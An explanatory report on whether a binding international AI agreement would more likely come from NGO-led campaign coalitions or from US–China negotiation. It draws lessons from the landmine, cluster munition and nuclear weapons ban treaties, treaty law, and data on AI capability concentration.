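# Who should start a binding international agreement on AI: campaign coalitions or the great powers

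## How treaties start and who can start them

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Some researchers, campaigners and officials want one for artificial intelligence (AI), but they disagree about who should start it. Some look to the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and a handful of small and medium-sized states secured without the United States, Russia or China. Others look to the nuclear agreements that Washington and Moscow negotiated with each other. The dispute is sharper for AI than for most subjects because the United States and China have most of the capability but few of the votes.

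### Binding agreements and political commitments

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. Its central rule is that a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. If 150 governments ban something by treaty, a 151st that has not joined may continue doing it, unless the ban becomes part of customary law over time. Customary law is the set of unwritten rules that states accept as binding on all.

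An agreement's title is a poor guide to whether it is a treaty. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives four tests: the parties intend to create legal rights and duties, they are states or international organisations with treaty-making power, international law governs the agreement, and it is in writing. Conventions, protocols and agreements can all meet these tests, as can some declarations. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment only set out aspirations, while the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

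Whether participants intended to be legally bound is hard to determine, and lawyers are still refining the test. In *Non-legally binding international agreements*, Fife (2026) presented draft conclusions to the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law. Under the draft, a clause stating that an agreement is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended. Some members of the drafting committee wanted to go further and presume that an agreement with such a clause is non-binding. Others objected that the rest of the text can contradict the clause, for instance by setting up a procedure for settling disputes. Without such a clause, lawyers have to weigh all the evidence together, case by case.

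An agreement that governments don't intend to be legally binding is a political commitment, which is a public promise. Most summit declarations on AI are political commitments. Governments can make them quickly because no parliament has to approve them, and can drop them without breaking the law. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Carnegie Endowment expected early progress on AI to come from such promises, because negotiating and ratifying conventions is slow and would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term.

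### From agenda to withdrawal

A treaty begins when someone, inside or outside government, persuades governments that a problem needs one. In spring 2023, three founders of the AI company OpenAI proposed an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, for superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). According to the Carnegie Endowment, the UN Secretary-General soon backed the idea.

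Governments then choose a forum: a standing UN body, a regional organisation, a special conference, or closed talks between two delegations. A standing body already has its own members and voting rule, so the choice of forum often affects the outcome more than the drafting does. Governments next agree on a mandate, which sets the scope of the negotiations, their deadline and the legal status of the resulting agreement. Delegations with a mandate to "discuss" a subject can meet for years without writing an article, whereas a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument by a fixed date gives the chair a task and a deadline to hold them to.

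Drafting ends in adoption, the formal act that fixes the text. Adoption does not bind any state, and in most large treaties neither does signature. A state that signs subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime, unless it makes clear that it will not join. It consents to be bound by ratifying. The time between signature and ratification allows governments to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so a president can negotiate and sign a treaty that the country never joins. A state may also attach reservations, which exempt it from particular provisions, unless the treaty forbids them or they would defeat its purpose.

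A treaty enters into force on the terms set in its text. If the text sets none, the default under the United Nations' Vienna Convention is that every negotiating state must first consent. Multilateral treaties commonly require a set number of ratifications instead, and some also require that certain kinds of state be among them. If the drafters of an AI treaty required, say, 40 ratifications from any states, it could enter into force without any of the leading AI-developing states. Requiring ratification by both the United States and China would prevent that, but it would also let either country keep the treaty from entering into force.

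A state may leave a treaty as its terms allow or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, a state generally may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must then give twelve months' notice. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with many parties, any innocent party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as serious cheating on an arms limit tends to do.

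### Who can start one

NGOs, companies and scientists cannot conclude treaties. When people credit an NGO with starting one, they mean it did most of the work that comes before a mandate to negotiate. The NGO frames the issue, for example by shifting attention from a weapon's military usefulness to the civilians it injures. It recruits a core group of the few states willing to sponsor, host and steer a negotiation. It gives evidence and draft language to foreign ministries that may have only one official working on the issue. It also shames reluctant states by publishing who blocked what and by raising the matter in their parliaments and newspapers.

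In the campaign route, NGOs and a core group of states start a process open to all states and write the text they want, whether or not the powers that have the capability take part. This route is attractive because no single government can stop it. But a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so the states whose conduct matters most can stay away. Supporters answer that a widely accepted ban makes some conduct embarrassing even for states it does not bind.

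The great-power route starts with direct negotiation between the states that hold most of the capability to be limited, so each state that signs has substantial capability to limit. But the talks happen only when those states want them, and rivals rarely want the same thing at the same time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, examines the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to place atomic energy under international control. They conclude that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like a way to lock in American dominance. In their account, the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons later, once each was vulnerable to the other and both gained from restraint. They doubt that the major powers yet share any comparable understanding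 about AI.

Many treaties follow neither a pure campaign route nor a pure great-power route. Two great powers can settle a text and then open it to everyone. A regional organisation can draft for its own members and invite outsiders to take part. Middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in the technology, can begin alone and weaken the text until a great power will sign. Campaigners can also skip the core group of states and press the great powers' governments to talk to each other. For AI, these mixed routes deserve as much attention as the pure ones.

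### One set of preferences, two results

Under the consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state objects, but states need not vote in favour. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties, uses this rule. Its members took up autonomous weapons in 2013. Under the United Nations' Vienna Convention, by contrast, a treaty conference adopts a text by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

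Suppose three states are negotiating over a weapon that only state C has. They can adopt a ban, adopt a mild duty to report stockpiles, or reach no agreement.

| State | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban | Reporting duty | Nothing |
| B | Ban | Reporting duty | Nothing |
| C | Reporting duty | Nothing | Ban |

If adoption requires a two-thirds vote, A and B adopt the ban. C votes against it, never ratifies, and keeps its weapons. If adoption requires consensus, C objects to the ban, and A and B fall back on the reporting duty, which nobody opposes. If all three ratify, C must report its stockpile. The states have the same preferences in both cases, so the voting rule determines whether they get a strict treaty without the only state that owns the weapon or a weaker one that includes it.

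If C instead prefers no agreement to the reporting duty, consensus produces no text, while a vote still produces a ban between two states that had nothing to give up. The case for voting is therefore strongest when the reluctant state would block any text, and the case for consensus when it would accept a useful one. Negotiators often cannot tell which kind of state they are facing, and C has good reason not to reveal it.

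If all 193 members of the United Nations voted at a treaty conference, 129 of them could adopt an AI treaty even if the United States and China, with one vote each, opposed it.

### Six questions for any case

Landmines, nuclear missiles and AI models have little in common as objects. The processes that tried to limit them are easier to compare, and six questions do most of the work:

1. **Who began it?** The first government to sign is often not the one that first pushed for talks, and the push may have come from outside government altogether.
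2. **How long did it take?** The clock runs from the first serious proposal to adoption, and then to entry into force.
3. **What does the text require?** A duty to destroy a stockpile and a duty to "consider measures" are both binding.
4. **Did the states holding the capability join?** A long list of parties can hide the absence of the two or three that count. This is the difference between a treaty's breadth (how many join) and its depth (how much it changes what they do).
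5. **How do the parties check compliance?** Inspections, data exchange and satellites are the usual means of verification, and some treaties have none.
6. **Did it last?** A treaty can expire, lose parties, or stay in force while its members ignore it.

### Who holds the capability in AI

For AI, the fourth question depends mostly on the United States and China. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, American developers have built every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the lag in late November at up to nine months.

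Other measures show a smaller gap. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an analyst's finding that the best Chinese model scored only 3 per cent below the best American one on LiveBench, a set of reasoning and analysis tasks, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year. The analyst also noted that only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. A gap of a few points on one test is compatible with a lag of several months, and no measure puts a third country level with these two.

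The size of the American lead affects whether either government would open talks. Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer. If they are typical, a wider lead will not by itself get Washington to negotiate.

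The United States and China produced far more notable AI models in 2025 than any other country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. A later count by South Korea's science ministry, which Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites, raised the first three figures to 59, 35 and 8 but kept the same order.

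Computing power is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as its American rival Nvidia. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips in China had the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This uncertainty would make it harder for inspectors to verify a limit by counting chips.

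Some other places have some control over AI through the supply chain. TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, although it began production in the United States in 2025. Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations. American firms also depend on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography systems (the machines that print circuits onto silicon), specialised memory, wafers and other equipment.

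A core group of middle powers could in theory bring more than votes to an AI treaty, but its members would be exposed to American pressure. Brookings notes that US export rules apply to some chip-making equipment made abroad, and that the middle powers rely on American processors, models and cloud services. It also describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that warns partners in a US-led supply-chain pact against joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send it.

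Private firms do nearly all AI development. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 87 came from industry alone and one from a university, by Stanford HAI's count. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Firms cannot be party to a treaty, so any limit would apply to them through national law, above all American and Chinese law.

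Governments can quickly restrict their own AI developers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user until the government lifted the controls.

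## The landmine ban of 1997 and the cluster munition ban of 2008

The standard example of the campaign route is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, usually called the Mine Ban Treaty or the Ottawa Treaty. These mines are small explosives that go off when a person steps on them or comes close. A ban on cluster munitions, which are bombs, rockets and shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area, followed in 2008 by much the same method. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Most members kept to the bans for years, but some began to leave in 2025.

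### A weak protocol

*The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (Williams, 1999) describes how the idea of a ban took hold among NGOs as the Cold War ended. Medical charities, refugee agencies and development groups had to rearrange their work around tens of millions of mines in dozens of countries, and they concluded that the weapon should be banned. In October 1992 six NGOs launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL): Handicap International from France, Medico International from Germany, the Mines Advisory Group from Britain, and Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation from the United States. Jody Williams became the coordinator. The campaign had no central office. Members planned together, then each lobbied its own government in its own way. They kept in touch by fax, which people then treated as more urgent than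 post.

A protocol to the CCW already set some rules on mines, and in February 1993 France asked for a conference to tighten them. Diplomats held four rounds of expert meetings to prepare for the conference, which met in three sessions from September 1995 to May 1996. Under the consensus rule, states that relied on mines could block any rule that would seriously restrict them. The amended protocol required armies to put enough metal in each mine for a detector to find, and either to fence off their minefields or to use mines that disarm themselves. Governments could delay complying with the main technical requirements for nine years. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the new restrictions "woefully inadequate".

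The United States, Russia and China all joined the protocol, which gives it one advantage over the later ban. The protocol resembles the reporting duty that state C could accept in the three-state example above. But membership has done little to restrain Russia. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports the ICBL's findings that Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and that the contamination there reflects the largest use of mines in decades.

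### Canada sets a deadline

In spring 1996, while the CCW talks dragged on, the ICBL asked governments that favoured a ban to identify themselves and meet as a group in Geneva. Williams recalls that the first meetings felt tentative, and that some campaigners feared governments would take over the process to weaken it. On 3 May, the day the CCW conference closed, Canada offered to host a meeting of pro-ban states that autumn.

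Fifty states and 24 observers came to Ottawa in October, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return by the end of 1997 to sign a finished treaty. Even the truly pro-ban states were horrified, Williams writes. But they had just endorsed a declaration supporting a ban, so they could hardly refuse to write one.

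Werner Ehrlich, an Austrian diplomat frustrated with the CCW, had already been working on a draft treaty since April. Sympathetic governments thought it premature, the European Union blocked its circulation at the Ottawa conference, and even the ICBL and the ICRC worried that it would distract from more urgent work. After Axworthy's announcement, Ehrlich's text became the basis for the negotiations. Delegates from 111 governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997, and delegates from 121 met in Bonn in April to discuss verification. The ICBL also wrote its own draft, and much of that draft's language ended up in the treaty.

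NGOs therefore supplied the evidence, the publicity and some of the wording, but a Canadian minister set the deadline and an Austrian official supplied the first draft. The ICRC made the cause more respectable, as its president had called for a worldwide ban in February 1994. Chance also played a part. Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through an Angolan minefield in front of cameras in January 1997, and died the day before the final conference opened.

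The United States understood what the change of forum meant, and in January 1997 it proposed negotiating a ban in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva that also works by consensus. Britain then suggested a mandate for talks there but could not get it accepted. Canada reportedly tried to keep the United States involved by proposing a looser agreement, a general convention with four protocols from which each state could choose, but the United States declined because it still hoped to move the talks to Geneva. France gave up on Geneva in late April and joined the Ottawa Process. Britain followed on 21 May, three weeks after a change of government. People who describe the ban as the work of small states tend to forget that two of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council were taking part before the last round.

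### Oslo without a veto

The final conference opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997. To participate fully, a state had to endorse a declaration committing it to a total ban, and two-thirds of the states present could adopt the text. The sponsors had gained these two rules by leaving the CCW. States that opposed a ban could no longer set its terms, and a state that wanted an exception had to persuade the others, who could outvote it.

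The United States arrived with a package of requests. It wanted:

- an exemption for mines in Korea, where it argued that they helped to hold off a North Korean attack
- permission to keep the anti-personnel mines that it packs together with anti-tank mines
- the option of delaying compliance for nine years
- a right to leave the treaty in wartime if its supreme national interests were at stake
- stronger verification

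The other delegations would not accept the exceptions. On 17 September the United States withdrew its proposals, and the next day the conference adopted the treaty. Williams believes that a consensus rule would inevitably have led to a severely weakened text, and that this was perhaps the first negotiation to end with a treaty stronger than its draft. She was not a neutral observer, but consensus negotiations in the CCW had produced a weak agreement on landmines only sixteen months earlier.

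Members promise never under any circumstances to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and they may not attach reservations. A member may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months run out, it stays bound until the war ends. The treaty has no inspectorate. Members report on their own stocks and minefields and can ask each other for explanations. Since 1998 the ICBL has also run a research network, the Landmine Monitor, which checks what governments report.

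In December 1997, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 countries signed the landmine treaty in Ottawa. It needed 40 ratifications and entered into force on 1 March 1999. Rutherford points out a precedent in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*: the Hague peace conference of 1899 also banned expanding bullets and chemical gases quickly, by majority vote and without many of the major powers. The precedent isn't encouraging, because European armies were using gas against each other by 1915.

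### What members and outsiders did

In November 2026 the landmine treaty had 162 parties. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) gives the results from that month's Landmine Monitor. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 have cleared all their known minefields. Of the 162 parties, 157 report having no stockpile. Greece and Ukraine still have stockpiles, in violation of the treaty. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Global Rift.

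The ban's record on casualties is weaker. The Monitor's yearly count of people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. It rose again as new wars broke out, reaching 6,929 in 2025, the highest since 2020. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the ban, accounted for half of the 2025 total, so the rise doesn't show that the ban failed among its members. The count also includes unexploded shells and the improvised mines of armed groups, which no government stockpile programme can reach. Parties to a ban can therefore do most of what it requires while the harm that prompted it continues elsewhere.

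For some time the United States acted almost like a member. It stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and stopped making them in 1997, and in 2014 President Obama restricted their use to the Korean peninsula. The policy has since changed with each president. Donald Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but approved a shipment of mines to Ukraine in 2024, and the second Trump administration lifted it again in 2025. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* quotes the Monitor's finding that US forces may have dropped anti-vehicle mines from the Gator system in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. Gator is one of the mixed systems that the United States had tried to exempt from the ban at Oslo. The White House would not comment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties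 hit a 5-year high* (2026).

Russia never stopped relying on mines. China has the least reported activity of the three. Human Rights Watch does not report any Chinese use or active production in the latest period, though China has not joined either.

### Bower's case for treaties without the great powers

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), Adam Bower argues that treaties like the landmine ban also change the behaviour of states that refuse to sign. He disagrees with scholars who assume that global rules need the support of the most powerful states. A review in E-International Relations places the book within a shift in opinion over the previous two decades, from weaker agreements full of concessions towards strong rules with incomplete membership.

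The argument depends on reputation. Once most governments have outlawed a weapon, a government that still uses it has to explain why. It may call its use exceptional or promise to join the ban one day, and critics at home and abroad can then hold it to what it said. Over time it may follow much of a treaty it never joined. American policy between 1997 and 2014 fits this description rather well.

Similarly, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) notes that Israel and Cambodia, neither of them party to the cluster munition ban, protested when they believed an enemy had used cluster munitions against them. A government that regarded the weapon as ordinary would have no reason to single it out. But a government can easily condemn a weapon without giving it up. China regularly votes for the annual UN resolution supporting the ban, yet Mines Action Canada (2026) lists it among nine countries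 with evidence of new cluster munition production.

Bower's argument is hard to test because concern for reputation and military convenience often lead to the same policy. The United States fought few wars after 1991 in which it needed anti-personnel mines, so it lost little by giving most of them up, and we can't tell from the restraint of a state outside the treaty in those years which motive was at work. A better test comes when the weapon looks useful again. Russia has used mines in Ukraine, and the United States has loosened its policy since 2024. The stigma probably did discourage the use of mines when the military gain was small, but it has not held back a government that thought the gain was large.

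### Anderson's doubts about who was speaking

Many lawyers and diplomats praised the Ottawa Process as a more democratic way of making international law, because the pressure had come from below. Anderson (2000), in *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines*, disputes this, arguing that NGOs are not elected and cannot be voted out. In Anderson's view, "international civil society" is not a public, and real democracy exists only at the local and national level. Anderson therefore sees the treaty as a step in the growth of a transnational elite, at the expense of processes in which voters have a say.

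Beier also argues that the campaign's claim to express global civil society may exceed its "material foundations", and notes that voices from many of the most heavily mined areas were missing. Williams's own account partly supports this. Most of the NGOs involved in the early years were in rich countries, and the campaign spread only later from mine-producing countries to mine-affected ones. By 1999 it had over 1,200 member organisations in 80 countries.

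None of this makes the treaty illegitimate, because only governments could vote at Oslo and ratify the treaty, and in democracies they answered to parliaments. Anderson's objection does seriously weaken the claim that a campaign's demands carry authority because the world's public supports them. The objection also has a practical side, which became visible in 2025, when the parliaments of five democracies approved leaving the treaty. A norm that activists and foreign ministries build together can turn out to have weak domestic support, so anyone who wants to start an AI treaty this way would also have to do the slower work of building support at home.

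### The method repeated

The campaign against cluster munitions is a fair test of whether the Ottawa landmine ban could be repeated. Many of the small explosives these weapons scatter fail to go off when they land and then lie in fields like mines. NGOs including Human Rights Watch founded the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003. Israel's heavy use of the weapon in southern Lebanon in 2006 gave the coalition an opportunity to press for a ban. That November, the CCW failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate one, and Norway announced that it would start talks elsewhere.

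The Oslo Process, which produced the cluster munition ban, closely copied the process behind the landmine ban. In February 2007, 46 states pledged to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. A core group (Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See) steered the text through a series of conferences, and 107 states adopted it in Dublin in May 2008.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
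|---|---|---|
| Deadline announced | October 1996 | February 2007 |
| Text adopted | September 1997 | May 2008 |
| Entry into force | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| Signatures at the opening ceremony | 122 | 94 |
| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Weapons destroyed by parties | Over 55 million mines | Nearly 1.5 million munitions, holding 179 million smaller explosives |
| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 |

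The method worked again, but with fewer members and more concessions. The United States did not attend the Dublin talks but lobbied its allies, and the final text lets members take part in military operations alongside states that still use cluster munitions. It also exempts some advanced weapons with few submunitions, provided each one can find its own target and disable itself if it fails. These clauses helped bring in NATO members such as Britain, France and Germany. Finland, Latvia and Poland stayed out, and Finland and Poland joined the landmine ban only in 2012.

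Members have kept the cluster munition ban almost completely. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan (2022-2026)* (2026) reports that all 41 parties with stockpiles to destroy had finished by mid-2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party since 2008. Among states outside the treaty, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and the United States and Türkiye disclosed plans to send more to Ukraine. Mines Action Canada counts at least 1,063 cluster munition casualties in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine.

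In 2011, campaigners helped block an agreement that great powers wanted, which complicates the usual story of campaigners building agreements and great powers blocking them. The United States, with support from Russia and China, backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states keep many of the rest. Its supporters argued that it would reach the largest stockpiles, which the Oslo treaty did not cover. About fifty states, urged on by the campaign, objected that a weak rule would make the weapon respectable again, and the talks collapsed. In terms of the earlier example, A and B turned down the reporting duty because they already had their ban. The objecting states may have been right about the stigma, but as a result the biggest owners accepted no new limits.

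Campaigners have since tried the method on nuclear weapons, which led to a treaty in 2017, and on autonomous weapons. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that parties to the CCW agreed in November 2026 to develop an instrument for them, but did not commit to making it binding.

### The withdrawals since 2025

Lithuania left the cluster munition ban on 6 March 2025, becoming the first state to withdraw from a humanitarian treaty banning a whole class of weapons. The remaining members expressed deep regret and warned that the withdrawal could set a precedent.

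States began to follow the precedent in less than four months. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the landmine ban, as did Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). All five cited the threat to their region from Russia. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The withdrawals were lawful because none of the five was at war, as a speaker explained at a briefing recorded in UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025).

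Poland and Finland plan to produce mines after leaving the landmine treaty. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, equal to more than a quarter of the number the treaty's members have destroyed since the 1990s. Polish officials have also talked of exporting mines to allies. Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028.

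Whether the mines will help is disputed. The ICRC points to the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq laid nearly nine million mines, expecting them to slow an advance for days, but attacking forces breached the minefields within hours. Ukraine draws the opposite lesson from its own war. The Ukrainian foreign ministry says Russia's mass use of mines has given the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage". Governments on Russia's border agree with Ukraine, and whether they stay in the treaty depends on their own judgement.

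Ukraine cannot lawfully leave the landmine treaty while the fighting lasts. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. Ukraine also cannot rely on the general right to suspend a treaty after another party's breach, because Russia never joined this one and so cannot have breached it. TASS, a Russian state news agency, reports in *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments* that the other members ruled at their twenty-second meeting that Ukraine remains bound. Human Rights Watch, which has no reason to favour Moscow, reaches the same legal conclusion and reports that Ukraine has made and used new mines, including types dropped by drones.

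This is an awkward result for the treaty's defenders. The drafters refused the American request for a right to withdraw during war because a ban on a weapon is of little use if it lapses in war. Their clause now binds an invaded country but not its invader, and neighbours that could still withdraw in time did so. Future governments may well notice this when deciding whether to join any such ban.

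Both treaties are nonetheless still working. Lebanon joined the landmine ban during a conflict, and the Marshall Islands and Tonga also joined. Croatia announced in March 2026 that it had finished clearing its land. The cluster munition ban gained only three members between 2021 and mid-2026 (Nigeria, South Sudan and Vanuatu), but 74 of its parties met in Vientiane in September 2026 and adopted a new five-year plan, according to VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted*. Timor-Leste declared at the meeting that it intends to join.

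### Why mines were a favourable case

A basic anti-personnel mine costs a few dollars, and no country's standing in the world depended on them. Armies could give them up and still keep close substitutes, because the treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines or devices that a soldier sets off by remote control. The victims were easy to see and photograph, and the NGOs campaigning for the ban had often treated them. The rule was also simple. A researcher with no access to military secrets can find out whether someone has stepped on a mine, so a network of volunteers and NGO staff could do part of an inspectorate's job.

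The end of the Cold War also helped, and Williams gives it much of the credit. It left governments freer to act without the two superpowers.

The withdrawals show that the most important of these conditions was how much governments thought their militaries needed mines. Mines are as cheap in 2026 as they were in 1997, and their victims are no less visible, but Poland and Finland now see a greater military need for them. Public sympathy persuaded governments to give up a weapon they thought they could do without, but it did not keep these two in the treaty once they changed their minds.

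Advanced AI differs from mines in that the United States and China both treat it as a source of national power and have no obvious substitute for it. A campaign coalition is more likely to secure a treaty against a narrow use of AI that armies and companies could give up with little loss, particularly one with identifiable victims. A limit on the most capable models would require the leading states to give up something they value far more than they valued mines.

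## The nuclear weapons ban of 2017

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) is the hardest test the campaign route has had. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. None of them took part in the 2017 negotiations, and none has joined the treaty since. It still entered into force in January 2021 and had 75 parties by December 2026.

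### Three conferences and a vote

An association of doctors launched the NGO behind the ban, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), in Australia in 2007, using the landmine campaign as a model. Disarmament groups had long wanted a convention under which the nuclear-armed states would dismantle their arsenals on an agreed schedule, but those states would have had to negotiate it, and they showed no interest. ICAN and some friendly governments settled for a ban they could get without those states, leaving the details of elimination for later.

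Norway hosted a conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013. Mexico held a second in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria a third in Vienna that December. Attendance grew from under 130 states to almost 160, and the United States and Britain came to Vienna. The choice of subject was shrewd because it moved the discussion from deterrence, where the nuclear powers are the experts, to burns, fallout and failed harvests, which doctors and the Red Cross know more about. Austria ended the Vienna meeting with a pledge to help "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and more than 120 governments endorsed it.

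In August 2016 a UN General Assembly working group, which the nuclear-armed states boycotted, recommended talks on a ban. A core group of Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa took the proposal to the full Assembly. On 23 December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene a conference in 2017 to negotiate "a legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons, leading towards their total elimination".

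### Why no one could veto it

Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States have a veto in the UN Security Council, but not in the General Assembly. Each member of the Assembly has one vote, and important decisions need a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions. The 113 states that voted to hold the talks made up 76 per cent. The conference that negotiated the treaty followed the Assembly's rules, so it could also adopt the text by a two-thirds majority. In the Conference on Disarmament, any one of the 65 members could have blocked the talks from starting.

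The sponsors of the landmine ban had left the UN system to escape the consensus rule, but those of the nuclear ban avoided the rule inside the UN, where they had a building, a secretariat and an invitation to every member state. This had been done before, in 1996, when India blocked a nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament and Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. But that treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. The 2017 ban required ratification by any 50 states.

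The UN General Assembly can convene a conference but cannot make anyone attend. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, the United States urged its NATO allies to boycott the talks, and all but the Netherlands did. The United States also held a press conference outside the UN to denounce the treaty. After only about four weeks of meetings, the negotiators adopted the text on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. Honduras supplied the fiftieth ratification in October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

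### What the treaty requires

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the treaty's text. Parties promise never under any circumstances to develop, test, make, acquire, possess, transfer or use nuclear weapons, or to threaten to use them. They may not let another state station such weapons on their territory, or "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty forbids. The last two rules matter most to American allies. Some NATO members host American nuclear bombs, and other allies, such as Japan, rely on an American promise to defend them with nuclear weapons. The treaty allows no reservations. A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice, subject to the same wartime limit as the landmine ban.

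The verification rules depend on what a state has. A party without nuclear weapons must keep whatever inspection agreement it already has with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), or conclude the agency's standard one. A nuclear-armed state can disarm first and then join, after which an international authority checks that its weapons programme is gone. It can also join while still armed, which involves more steps:

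1. It takes its weapons off operational status at once.
2. Within 60 days it submits a plan for destroying them and closing or converting the facilities that made them.
3. It negotiates the plan with the international authority, and the other parties approve the result.
4. It carries out the plan by a fixed deadline. The parties' first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, set this at ten years, with a possible extension of up to five.
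5. It accepts IAEA inspections thorough enough to give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material.

The treaty does not name the authority that would do the checking. Its drafters could hardly have designed a system for inspecting warheads when none of the countries negotiating it had any. Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, reports that the parties are still discussing which body and which techniques to use.

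### Members and the first review

Another 26 states have signed the treaty without ratifying it. None of the 75 parties had nuclear weapons when it joined. Most are in Latin America, Africa, South-East Asia and the Pacific, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand have also joined. The parties include South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them, and Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested its own. Brazil helped to sponsor the negotiations but had not ratified the treaty by March 2026. Sweden and Switzerland voted for the text but never signed it.

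The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, and 46 other states attended as observers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus.

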